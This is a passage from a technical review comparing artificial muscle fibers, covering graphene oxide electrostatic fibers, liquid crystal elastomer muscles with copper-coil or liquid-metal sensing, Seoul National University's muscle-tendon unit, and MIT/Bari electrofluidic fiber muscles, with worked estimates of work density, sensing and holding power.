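In *Liquid crystalline reduced graphene oxide composite fibers as artificial muscles*, Gao, Liu and Yang (2023) started with graphene oxide, which is graphene with oxygen groups attached so that it disperses in water. In a concentrated dispersion, the sheets line up by themselves to form the liquid crystal mentioned in the title. This order matters while the fiber is being spun, but the finished fiber, unlike an LCE, does not move by losing it.

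The team mixed four parts graphene oxide with one part conducting polymer and squeezed the mixture into a bath that drew out the water. They then dried the fiber on a spool and removed much of its oxygen with acid, which made it more conductive. The fiber is structured like a brick wall, with graphene sheets as the bricks and the polymer as the mortar. Its stiffness is about 1,000 MPa, a thousand times that of the soft rubber in the earlier examples.

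The team moved the fiber by connecting it to 5,000 volts, with the other terminal on a distant metal plate. All the sheets took on the same charge and pushed one another apart. The sheets on the inside of the curve had packed together more tightly while the fiber dried on the spool, so the push was uneven and the fiber bent. A fiber 55 mm long and 50 micrometres thick reached an angle of 29 degrees in 32 milliseconds, much faster than any of the heated fibers described above.

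The polymer pulls the sheets back together when the voltage is off. A graphene-only fiber bent further in a comparison test, but it stayed bent at 18 degrees after three cycles.

A single fiber delivered at most 30 joules per kilogram, so the team twisted graphene fibers together with nylon yarn. Friction against the nylon also damped a violent shaking that set in above 10,000 volts. The best combination had two graphene fibers and one strand of nylon. Weighing 1.1 milligrams in all, it lifted a 2-gram weight in 80 milliseconds at 5,000 volts, bending by 22.4 degrees. Gao and colleagues calculated the work density as

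W = Mgl(1 − cos α)/m

where M is the mass of the weight, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the yarn, α the bending angle and m the mass of the yarn. If the yarn was 55 mm long, like the single fiber, the weight rose by about 4 mm. That is a strain of 7.5% and a work density of 74 J/kg, in line with the 75 J/kg in the abstract. Dividing the work by the lifting time gave a power density of 924 W/kg in the abstract and 929 in the main text. These figures include the nylon but not the high-voltage supply.

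The work density and the 10,000 cycles appear in the same sentence of the abstract but come from different tests. The yarn kept its bending angle for 10,000 cycles with nothing hanging from it, while the lifting figures are averages over 10 cycles.

The reported stress of 2.62 MPa is the load per unit area that the yarn could carry while it moved, not how hard it could pull on a tendon. The high voltage interfered with the force sensor, so the team calculated the stress by dividing the hanging weight by the yarn's cross-section. The weight puts the same stress on the yarn even when the voltage is off.

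A larger yarn made of 16 strands lifted 26 grams, but its work density was lower than that of smaller yarns, at 12 J/kg. The team attributes the drop to friction between the strands.

The team also built a wing that flapped five times a second through about 30 degrees, and 40 times a second through about 4 degrees. A pair of tail fins worked even under water, though they opened only about 10 degrees when moving 1.5 times a second.

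The 2023 fiber has one clear advantage over an LCE for holding a position, because it stayed bent for as long as the voltage was on and drew so little current that it produced no measurable heat. Higher voltages generally gave larger angles, so it could in principle hold any angle within a range, although below about 3,000 volts it bent slightly the wrong way. Gao and colleagues describe no self-sensing or feedback, so nothing would correct the angle if the load changed.

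Its main limitation for a hand or an eye is that it bends, which can flap a wing, while a tendon needs something that shortens. Yang acknowledges in Graphene-Info that the actuators are good for bending but not for twisting or making knots, and says the group was looking at other shapes and materials.

### What later fibers kept

CoilLCE is much more similar to the Korean fiber than to the 2023 fiber from Yang's own laboratory. Both are LCEs and, if Sabah's figure is right, they contain similar amounts of graphene, 0.25% in CoilLCE and 0.3% in the Korean fiber. The Penn team dropped the laser and the high voltage and returned to heat, which Yang had criticised three years earlier as slow and inefficient. The coil makes the slow movement controllable, but doesn't make it faster or more efficient.

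Graphene was the reinforcement, heater and sensor in the KAIST fiber, but in CoilLCE a copper coil does the heating and sensing. The coil was needed because, as TechSpot reports, the elastomer and graphene alone could not hold a position. Kim had already told Fadelli in 2022 that sophisticated movement would require controlling each fiber individually.

Graphene reportedly softened CoilLCE, but a similar amount stiffened the KAIST fiber. The type of graphene might explain part of the difference. Sabah describes Penn's graphene as a multilayer powder, and thicker flakes have less surface per gram, so they reinforce the rubber less. That could explain a smaller gain in stiffness, but not a loss. Either the Penn recipe or its processing must have changed the rubber in some other way, or the accounts are comparing CoilLCE with something other than the same LCE without graphene.

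Other groups have shown that muscle fibers don't need graphene or twisting. *Research Progress in Thermal Functional Fibers* describes an LCE microfiber that contracts by more than 50% in less than a second, with a work density of 203 kJ/m³. The single KAIST strand achieved more than twice that, about 470 kJ/m³, but the microfiber survived a million loading cycles at 90 °C with no sign of wear.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large stroke radially oriented MXene composite fiber tensile artificial muscles*, also used stacked sheets, but replaced graphene with MXene, a sheet-like titanium carbide. Stacking the sheets along the fiber made it contract lengthwise without twisting, which the 2023 Penn fiber did not do.

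In *Cytocompatible liquid crystal elastomer fibers*, Benecke, Aibibu and Cherif (2026) instead prioritized making a muscle that does not poison living cells. They used a different liquid crystal and compared their fiber with ones based on RM82, the compound in the KAIST fiber. Their fiber did up to 31.2 joules of work per kilogram, about a twentieth of the Korean record, and contracted in as little as 0.47 second. For an artificial heart muscle, being harmless to cells could well matter more than the lower work output.

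## Seoul National University's muscle and tendon unit, 2026

The Harvard and Penn fibers each rely on a single electrical signal, which cannot fully separate a change in temperature from a change in load. Yong-Lae Park's group at Seoul National University built an LCE muscle that senses both its length and the force on it. They modelled it on a biological muscle and its tendon, which work as a unit. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Muscle-Tendon Complex of Liquid Crystal Elastomer for Bidirectional Afferent-Efferent Signaling* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) went online in August 2025 and appeared in *Advanced Materials* in January 2026.

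### How a muscle and its tendon sense length and force

Muscle spindles are small bundles of specialised fibers embedded in a muscle. They lie parallel to the fibers that pull, so they lengthen and shorten with the muscle. A human muscle can have fewer than ten spindles or more than 1,000, depending on its size and function, according to *Linking cortex and contraction*.

Golgi tendon organs sit where the muscle fibers meet the tendon, in line with the pull. *Development and verification of a physiologically motivated internal controller* describes their signal as proportional to the force in the tendon.

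*The Dynamics of Voluntary Force Production in Afferented Muscle Influence Involuntary Tremor* uses a computer model in which the two sensors have opposite effects. Stretched spindles excite the muscle, making it resist the stretch, while tendon organs inhibit it as the force rises. Stephens, Ting and Cope (2025) point out in *Computing muscle mechanical state variables from combined proprioceptive sensory feedback* that, in extreme cases, people who lose this feedback can walk only with considerable conscious effort.

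Spindles respond to force and to the speed of a stretch as well as to length, so the nervous system has to combine several signals. Stephens and colleagues studied how it might do this in the calf muscle of a rat. A motor stretched the muscle by 3 mm at five different speeds, three times at each, while the team recorded from three nerve fibers. The group Ia and group II fibers came from spindles, and the group Ib fiber came from a tendon organ.

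In the team's model, the firing rate of each spindle nerve depends on F, the force on the muscle tissue in newtons, and F′, the rate at which that force changes in newtons per second:

Ia rate = 337.8 F + 33.6 F′

II rate = 182.8 F + 4.9 F′

Suppose the Ia nerve fires 101 times a second. The muscle could be under a steady force of 0.3 newton, or under a force of 0.2 newton that is rising by 1 newton per second. The group II nerve would fire about 55 times a second in the first case and 41 in the second, so the two rates together distinguish the cases. This works even if each nerve responds to both force and its rate of change, as long as the two nerves respond to them in different proportions.

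Tendon organs help show whether a muscle is pulling or being stretched by something else. They respond to the total force on the muscle tissue, while in this model the group II nerve responds only to the part applied from outside. Subtracting the outside force from the total gives the force the muscle generates itself. In the rat, the tendon organ fired about 129 times a second for each newton and the group II nerve about 183 times. If they fired 64 and 37 times a second, the total force would be 0.5 newton and the outside force 0.2, so the muscle would be generating 0.3.

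When the motor stretched the resting muscle, the two estimates largely cancelled out, as they should. But the team only simulated active contraction, by adding a constant to the tendon organ's signal. The analysis also used data from only one animal.

### One part pulls and another senses

The Seoul muscle combines nematic LCE, whose aligned rods make it contract when heated, with isotropic LCE, whose rods have no common direction. Channels of liquid metal inside the LCE heat it and sense its length and force.

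heise online's *Humanoid Robots* describes two channels with separate jobs. One carries the heating current and makes the muscle contract, and the other measures the muscle's state. The article places the LCE inside the channels, but the paper's abstract describes the channels as embedded in the LCE, which makes more sense because a liquid needs walls around it.

Separate channels help keep the signals apart because the sensing channel doesn't have to carry the large heating current. The isotropic rubber probably helps too, because it doesn't shorten when heated, so if a channel inside it changes length, the likely cause is a pull from outside.

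A channel's position determines what it measures, as with the sensors in a biological muscle. A channel alongside the contracting rubber follows the muscle's length, while a channel in line with it, like a tendon, stretches in proportion to the force. According to heise online, the two channels run roughly parallel, which would suit a length sensor. At least part of a channel would have to be in line with the pull to sense force directly. The abstract does not give the layout or explain how the controller calculates length and force from the readings.

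Suppose an artificial tendon is a 20 mm piece of isotropic rubber with liquid metal inside, as thick as the example fiber from the earlier sections and with a stiffness of 1 MPa. If the fiber pulls on it with 0.08 newton, the tendon stretches by about 10%, or 2 mm, and the resistance of the liquid metal rises by about 21%, which is easy to measure. The fiber can contract by 30 mm, but 2 mm of that movement is lost to stretching the tendon.

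Given the force, the controller could work out the muscle's length from the heating channel's resistance. That resistance depends on temperature and length, and length depends on temperature and force. For a known force, only one combination of temperature and length fits the measured resistance, at least while the muscle is partway through its contraction and if hysteresis is small. Two mixed signals therefore give two separate quantities, as they do in the rat's nerves.

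Heat can still disturb the force reading. If heat from the muscle raised the resistivity of the tendon's metal by 2%, the controller would register this as an extra stretch of 1%, equivalent to about a tenth of the fiber's full force. The rubber's stiffness may also change as it warms. Moving the tendon away from the heater could reduce both errors, but it would make the device longer.

Park had already imitated the two biological sensors in an air-driven artificial muscle. Seoul National University's *Prof. Yong-Lae Park's Team Develops Artificial Muscle Embedded With Soft Sensors* (2019) describes the flat muscle, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, and its thin, stretchable sensors, which measured contraction and force at the same time. An electrically heated LCE needs no air supply, but its sensors have to work next to a heater.

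### Liquid metal or copper

The resistance of liquid metal depends on both its length and its temperature, while the resistance of the Penn fiber's copper coil probably depends only on temperature. The table compares the two in the example fiber, which shortens by 30% between 20 and 80 °C. Its figures are based on an assumed 10% rise in the liquid metal's resistivity from heating, about as much as in the Harvard fiber at low power.

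| What happens to the fiber | Copper coil's resistance | Liquid metal's resistance |
|---|---|---|
| It warms from 20 to 80 °C and shortens freely | rises 24% | falls 46% |
| It warms from 20 to 80 °C but cannot shorten | rises 24% | rises 10% |
| It is at 80 °C and the load grows by 1 gram | hardly changes | rises 2.5% |

The copper coil gives the same reading whether a finger moves freely or is stuck against an object. The resistance of liquid metal falls in one case and rises in the other, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

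That difference can be dangerous if the controller is only set to reach a target resistance, as in the control loop that Kotikian and colleagues used at Harvard. This controller adds current whenever the resistance is too high. If an object prevents the fiber from shortening, the extra current only heats the metal, which raises the resistance further, so the controller adds still more current. The fiber could overheat unless the controller also limits the current or temperature. With a copper coil, the controller stops heating the fiber at the target temperature. A force signal like the one in the Seoul muscle could solve the problem for liquid metal, because the controller could detect that an object was blocking the finger.

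Liquid metal also lets the rubber move more freely. Kent and colleagues, who built the earlier Carnegie Mellon actuator, note that rigid heating elements had restricted LCE muscles, especially when the muscles had to bend. Coiling the copper reduces this problem but requires a lot of wire.

Their alloy of gallium and indium conducts only about a seventeenth as well as copper, so a straight channel 100 mm long and 0.06 mm wide would have the same 10 Ω resistance as the example copper coil. It could run on the same small current, without the thick cables that the Harvard fiber needs.

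But such a thin channel might not last. At a quarter of an ampere, the current per unit of area would be about three times the highest in the Harvard fiber, which would make the kind of damage that broke Carnegie Mellon's early channel more likely. Kent and colleagues cite a measurement on thin films of liquid gallium in which expected lifetime falls in proportion to the current raised to the power of 3.2. Doubling the current through a channel would therefore cut its expected life to about a ninth. Copper wire of similar thickness can easily carry a quarter of an ampere.

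This damage can also be mistaken for movement. In Carnegie Mellon's tests, a channel's resistance rose by more than 15% once the current was within half an ampere of the level at which the channel failed, and the circuit then broke within 90 seconds. A controller that used resistance to measure length would interpret a 15% rise as a stretch of about 7%. It would add current to shorten the muscle, which would speed up the failure. A sensing channel that carries only a small current should largely avoid this problem, though the heating channel would still be at risk.

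Reversing the current helps prevent such failures. When the Carnegie Mellon team repeatedly pushed a channel into the unstable range and restarted from zero in the same direction, the channel failed within three cycles. When the team reversed the current instead, channels lasted eight cycles, and one reached 122 °C with repeated reversals, which is hot enough to drive many LCEs. A robot's finger would need to last far more than eight cycles.

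Copper is therefore better for controlling temperature and probably for durability, and liquid metal is better for detecting movement and changes in load. A muscle could also use both, with a copper coil to measure temperature and a short liquid-metal tendon to measure force. If the load increased by one gram, the controller could calculate that the example fiber had stretched by about 1 mm and heat it a little more. This would correct the Penn fiber's main weakness without passing the heating current through liquid metal.

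### The finger and the gripper

Cho and colleagues arranged their muscles in an antagonistic pair and demonstrated closed-loop control in a robotic finger and a gripper. According to heise online, the grippers could pick up objects gently, sense their size and firmness, and respond without further instructions.

The muscle's length and force are enough to determine an object's size and hardness. As the gripper closes, the force stays low until the fingers touch the object, and the muscle's length at that moment indicates the object's size. The force then rises quickly if the object is hard and slowly if it is soft. A gripper with only a temperature signal could squeeze just as gently, but it could not tell a large sponge from a small stone.

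An antagonistic pair also makes sensing easier because when one muscle heats up and bends a joint, it stretches its cool partner. The partner's temperature hardly changes, so a liquid-metal channel inside it can measure the joint's angle with little error from heat. On the 10 mm pulley from earlier examples, a 30-degree turn would stretch a 100 mm partner by about 5% and raise the channel's resistance by nearly 11%. The resistance of a copper coil in the partner would hardly change. The advantage shrinks when both muscles are hot, as they would be after several quick turns. The abstract says the pair improves control and coordination, but does not say whether the team used the cool muscle as a sensor.

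The demonstration also weakens Sung's claim that the Penn muscle's feedback control was a first. The Seoul group had published closed-loop control of an antagonistic LCE pair 15 months earlier, and Penn's use of separate LCE muscles around a joint had seemed the most likely basis for the claim. The Penn team may still have been the first to use a copper coil as the sensor, or to control a pair of robotic eyes this way.

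It is less clear whether the Seoul muscle held an intermediate position. Closed-loop control makes this possible, and heise online reports that the pair allowed precise control of contraction and tension. But neither the article nor the abstract describes a finger stopping partway and staying there, or gives a holding time. A gripper that closes on an object is weaker evidence, because the object can stop the fingers.

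Neither source gives figures for the muscle's strain, force or sensing error, so we can't tell whether it senses position more accurately than the Penn fiber. Similar devices give some idea of what an LCE with liquid-metal heating can do. The Carnegie Mellon actuator did only 9.2 joules of work per kilogram, less than a quarter of the Harvard fiber's best result. *Biomimetic Prosthetic Hand Enabled by Liquid Crystal Elastomer Tendons* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes LCE strips with liquid-metal heaters that bend the fingers of a prosthetic hand. The strips contracted by up to 43.6% and reached a stress of about 0.54 MPa, more than five times what human muscle can sustain. Although the paper calls them tendons, the strips did the pulling, as the muscle does in the Seoul device.

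The Seoul group has not solved slow cooling either. According to heise online, it plans to improve the structure and add active cooling so that the muscle returns to its original shape faster. The cooling system will have to take the sensors into account, because cooling only the heating channel or only the sensing channel could upset the calibration between them.

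## A fluid-driven fiber muscle reported in 2026

Engineers at the MIT Media Lab and the Politecnico di Bari in Italy built a liquid-driven muscle from fibers about 2 mm thick and described it in *Science Robotics* in March 2026. An electric field pushes liquid out of one muscle and into another, so the first lengthens while the second shortens. Because the muscle runs on liquid, it does not have to cool before it can relax. The abstract of *Electrofluidic fiber muscles* (Afsar, 2026) gives a response time of 0.3 second and a contraction of 20%, about as far as human muscle normally shortens.

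Ozgun Kilic Afsar, a doctoral candidate at the Media Lab, and Vito Cacucciolo, a professor in Bari, led the work. MIT News' *A new type of electrically driven artificial muscle fiber* lists the other authors as Wedyan Babatain and Hiroshi Ishii at the Media Lab and Gabriele Pupillo and Gennaro Vitucci in Bari.

Cacucciolo, Nabae and colleagues had tried a similar combination six years earlier, in *Electrically-Driven Soft Fluidic Actuators Combining Stretchable Pumps With Thin McKibben Muscles* (2020). They connected a flat, soft pump to a single thin muscle, which pulled with up to 0.84 newton but shortened by only 2.2%. Its force took 14 seconds to build up, mainly because the liquid responded slowly to the electric field. In *Fiber pumps for wearable fluidic systems* (2023), Smith, Cacucciolo and Shea used a liquid that responded faster and made the pump itself into a fiber.

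### How an electric field moves the liquid

The 2023 pump is a polyurethane tube with two thin copper wires wound side by side along its inner wall. It has no moving parts, and the liquid it pumps is an electrical insulator. The pump works in four steps.

1. A power supply applies several thousand volts between the two wires.
2. At the negative wire, molecules of the liquid pick up electrons and become negative ions.
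3. The field pulls the ions toward the positive wire, and they drag the surrounding liquid with them.
4. At the positive wire, the ions give up their extra electrons.

Each turn of the negative wire sits closer to the positive turn on one side than to the one on the other. The field is stronger across the narrower gap, so more liquid moves that way. Swapping the two voltages reverses the flow.

The wires were 0.8 mm apart, and the field reached 8,000 volts per millimetre, so the supply had to provide 6,400 volts. The current stayed below 0.11 milliampere. Pressure builds up along the tube, and a metre of it produced about 100 kPa, roughly atmospheric pressure. The 2026 pumps produce up to 900 kPa per metre, according to the Media Lab's project page, *Electrofluidic Fiber Muscles (Science Robotics)* (Afsar, Pupillo and colleagues). At that rate, 11 cm of pump would produce 100 kPa.

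### How pressure becomes contraction

A thin McKibben muscle, which is a soft tube inside a braided sleeve, provides the pull. When liquid enters, the tube swells and pushes the sleeve outward. The sleeve's strands cannot stretch, so the sleeve shortens as it widens.

For an ideal muscle without friction and with an infinitely thin, soft inner tube, *Electrically-driven phase transition actuators to power soft robot designs* (2024) gives the force as

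F = P × b² × (3 cos²θ − 1) / (4πn²)

where P is the pressure, b the length of a strand, n the number of turns it makes around the muscle, and θ the angle between the strand and the muscle's long axis. The angle grows as the muscle shortens. At about 54.7 degrees, 3 cos²θ equals 1 and the force drops to zero, so more pressure cannot shorten the muscle any further.

The table applies the formula to a muscle that is 2 mm thick, has strands at 30 degrees when relaxed, and contains liquid at 100 kPa.

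| Contraction | Force |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.57 N |
| 10% | 1.03 N |
| 20% | 0.55 N |
| 30% | 0.13 N |
| 33% | 0 N |

A real muscle pulls less, because some of the pressure goes into stretching the inner tube.

The muscle behaves like a spring, as a heated LCE fiber does. Under a load of 0.55 newton and a steady pressure of 100 kPa, it settles at 20%.

### Why the muscle starts out under pressure

Earlier pumps of this type drew their liquid from an open reservoir, which is awkward in a mobile robot. The 2026 design has a closed circuit with a pump between two McKibben muscles, and each muscle serves as the other's reservoir. Afsar told MIT News that the reason for the antagonistic pair was the need to store liquid rather than a wish to imitate biology.

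In a closed circuit, the pump draws liquid from the relaxed muscle. If the muscles are merely full, that muscle has little liquid to spare, and the pressure at the pump's inlet drops sharply. The liquid used in 2023 boils at room temperature below about 27 kPa, forming vapor bubbles (cavitation). A gas usually withstands a much weaker electric field than the liquid does, so a spark can jump through the bubbles and damage the pump.

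The team prevented this by filling both muscles under pressure from the start. Suppose this bias pressure is 100 kPa above atmospheric pressure, or 200 kPa in total, and the pump creates a difference of 100 kPa between two identical muscles. The pressure then rises to about 250 kPa in one muscle and falls to about 150 kPa in the other, still far above the pressure at which the fluid would boil. According to Afsar's abstract, preventing cavitation let the team raise the voltage by 200%, to three times its earlier value.

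Bias pressure also tripled the contraction that a given pump pressure produced, because thin McKibben muscles do not contract in proportion to their pressure. For illustration, when a pump adds 50 kPa, a muscle might shorten by 2% if it starts at atmospheric pressure, but by 6% if it starts at a bias pressure 100 kPa higher.

Afsar says in MIT News that the muscle contracts most within one range of bias pressure, and that raising the pressure further can make it respond faster but contract somewhat less. The article does not explain why, but a possible mechanical reason is that a muscle under high pressure is already partly contracted, so it has less movement left. It is also stiffer, so the pump has to move less liquid to change its pressure. The thin muscle of 2020 needed 83 microlitres to reach 20 kPa, which a pump delivering 100 microlitres a second would supply in a little under a second.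 A muscle twice as stiff would need half as much liquid and half the time.

A designer can therefore tune a muscle for greater contraction or greater speed before sealing it, and can make a second adjustment by choosing how many pumps to connect to how many muscles. No account gives figures for how much contraction a muscle loses for a given gain in speed.

### What the muscles did

The team built a different arrangement for each of three tasks, so the best figures do not all belong to one muscle.

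The fastest device was a lever that threw small objects, moving at 180 mm per second. Four pumps side by side supplied its pair of muscles. According to the abstract, it launched objects in less than 0.3 second, while the project page gives a response time of less than 0.2 second.

The strongest was a bundle that lifted 4 kilograms by 30 millimeters. The abstract says this load is 200 times the muscle's weight, so the muscle would weigh 20 grams. heise online's *Researchers develop electrofluidically powered muscles for quiet robots* says 400 times, but the abstract is the better source. The lift took about 1.2 joules, or 59 joules per kilogram of muscle, which is more than the Harvard fiber's best result but less than a tenth of the best KAIST bundle's. The 20 grams probably do not include the power supply, since the one that Smith and colleagues used in 2023 weighed 35 grams.

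In the third arrangement, the team wove muscles and pumps into a flat biceps and triceps, which bent a robot arm by 40 degrees. A person could shake the robot's hand because the arm yielded under pressure. The abstract presents the handshake as a sign of softness, and heise online as a sign of force.

The abstract also reports a power density of 50 watts per kilogram, the same as a human biceps can sustain. At that rate, the bundle would need a little over a second to lift the 4 kilograms, but the accounts do not give the duration of the lift.

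They also give no operating voltage, electricity use, efficiency or lifetime for the 2026 muscle. The best available guide to its lifetime is the 2023 pump, which ran continuously for up to six days before deposits covered its electrodes. A robot that ran its pumps for eight hours a day would reach six days of pumping in 18 days. The newer pumps might last longer because of the bias pressure, or wear out sooner if they work at a higher voltage. Smith and colleagues also used three of the 2023 pumps to drive three liquid-filled fibers that lengthen under pressure. The fibers moved a 200-gram weight 2.4 times a second for at least 5,000 cycles, or about 35 minutes.

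In MIT News, Herbert Shea of the Swiss technical university EPFL calls the muscle a major advance and is described as not associated with the research. Shea did not work on the 2026 paper but knows the technology very well and is hardly an outsider, having been an author of both the 2020 and the 2023 pump papers. In the 2020 paper, Shea and Cacucciolo also declared a financial interest in a patent application.

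### Sensing and holding a position

The accounts do not mention a sensor in the muscle or feedback control, so the Penn, Harvard and Seoul fibers are ahead in this respect. CORDIS's *Fluid circulation for the future of robotics* says that ROBOFLUID, a project in Bari funded by the European Research Council, plans to use the liquid's velocity, pressure and temperature to sense the state of a device and its surroundings. The project also aims to make low-cost, dexterous robot hands possible, but the 2026 demonstrations did not include a hand with separately moving fingers.

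A pressure sensor alone could not determine the muscle's length, a weakness similar to that of Penn's copper coil. In the ideal muscle above, one more gram of load at a contraction of 20% would lengthen a 100 mm fiber by about 0.2 mm even at constant pressure. An LCE fiber of the same thickness, with the stiffness assumed earlier, would lengthen by about as much. To calculate the length, the controller would need a measurement of either the load or the amount of liquid in the muscle, as well as the pressure.

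The accounts also do not describe the muscle holding an intermediate position. It very likely can, since a steady voltage produces a steady pressure. In the 2023 tests, the fibers that lengthen under pressure moved farther as the voltage rose and followed almost the same path back as it fell. Such a muscle could stop partway without feedback if the load stayed the same. It is unknown how long the 2026 muscle could hold a position or how far it would drift.

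### Liquid compared with heat

The Harvard fiber represents heat-driven muscles here because comparable figures for the Penn fiber are missing. In the fluid column, the voltage and current come from the 2023 pumps, and the work is calculated from the 4-kilogram lift.

| | Fluid-driven muscle | Heat-driven Harvard fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.3 s | 10 s to reach 90% of full contraction |
| Contraction | 20% | up to 50% |
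| Work per contraction | 59 J/kg | up to 40.7 J/kg |
| Voltage | 6,400 V | about 0.5 V |
| Current | less than 0.11 mA | up to 9.3 A |

The fluid-driven muscle's clearest advantage is speed, especially when relaxing. Reversing the voltage should drive the liquid back as quickly as it came, while an LCE relaxes only as heat escapes. The gap narrows in very thin fibers, because heat leaves them faster but liquid flows less easily through narrower tubes. Halving a tube's inner diameter makes its resistance to flow 16 times as high, though the muscle then needs only a quarter as much liquid. Fluid power therefore suits a finger that has to move quickly, but heat may be fast enough for a muscle as small as one at the corner of an eyelid.

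Both kinds of muscle use power to hold still. The pump has no valve, so the liquid flows back when the voltage drops. Smith and colleagues measured about 0.9 watt per metre of pump, close to the 0.75 watt estimated for the example LCE fiber. However, a metre of pump at 100 kPa could hold 0.55 newton with one ideal muscle, compared with 0.08 newton for the LCE fiber at 0.1 MPa. It could also hold ten muscles at that pressure for the same 0.9 watt, because no liquid has to flow once they have stopped moving. Every additional LCE fiber, by contrast, needs its own heat. The ten muscles would fill more slowly and all move together, but a designer wants the muscles in a thick bundle to move together. A small valve that trapped the liquid could bring the holding power close to zero, but it would add another part that can fail.

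A small battery can power the heat-driven Penn coil almost directly, but a pump needs thick insulation and a converter that produces thousands of volts. *Low-voltage electrohydraulic actuators for untethered robotics* (2024) describes the electronics for such voltages as bulky and inefficient. If each of the 24 muscle pairs in the imagined face had its own 35-gram supply, the supplies alone would weigh 840 grams. A shared supply would be lighter but would need 24 high-voltage switches.

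The current is small enough to limit the danger to people. Cacucciolo and colleagues note that their portable supply could deliver no more than 0.1 milliampere, a tenth of the lowest level they consider harmful. Other high-voltage muscles already run at much lower voltages. *Low-voltage and high-output dielectric elastomer actuators for untethered soft machines* (Peng, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of electric muscle that works at 200 volts. Bringing the pumps' wires closer together would reduce the voltage they need. A gap of 0.1 mm would need only 800 volts for the same field, but even a small flaw in the winding could then cause a short circuit.

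Leaks threaten only the fluid-driven muscle, since CoilLCE is solid throughout. The 2020 muscle's pressure changed by 0.24 kPa per microlitre, so losing an ordinary 50-microlitre drop would lower it by 12 kPa. In the 2026 design, a slow leak would also use up the bias pressure and eventually bring back cavitation. The accounts do not report how well the muscles hold their pressure over weeks or months. Electrical breakdown is a related risk, and *Resilient and Flexible Electrohydrodynamics Pumps for Human–Machine Interfaces* warns that sudden shocks and external stresses make it more likely in everyday use. The pumps in that paper can keep working after a breakdown, and one application was a prosthetic hand with McKibben muscles.

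Cacucciolo expects that designers can pack the fluid-driven fibers tightly and spread them through a robot's body. The fibers produce little heat, so they don't need air between them, and a pump can wind around a bundle of muscles or run through a fabric. One pump serves two muscles, so 24 pairs would need 48 wires, compared with 96 for separately wired LCE fibers. But the pumps take up space. Forty-eight muscles and 24 pumps, each 2 mm thick, would form a strip more than 14 cm wide if laid side by side, compared with 5 cm for the LCE fibers. The ideal McKibben muscle also gets 44% thicker when it shortens by 20%, while an LCE gets only 12% thicker. Pumps of the 2023 type kink when bent to a radius of less than about 3 mm, which limits how they can be routed around an eye socket or a knuckle.

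A robot could also use the pumps to cool heat-driven muscles. Smith and colleagues put five pumps in a glove, where they carried chilled liquid around the fingers and cooled the tubing within two seconds. A pump around a CoilLCE fiber could stay off while the fiber held its position and switch on only when the fiber had to relax. But the liquid in the glove boils at about 61 °C, so a fiber working at 80 °C would need a different liquid.
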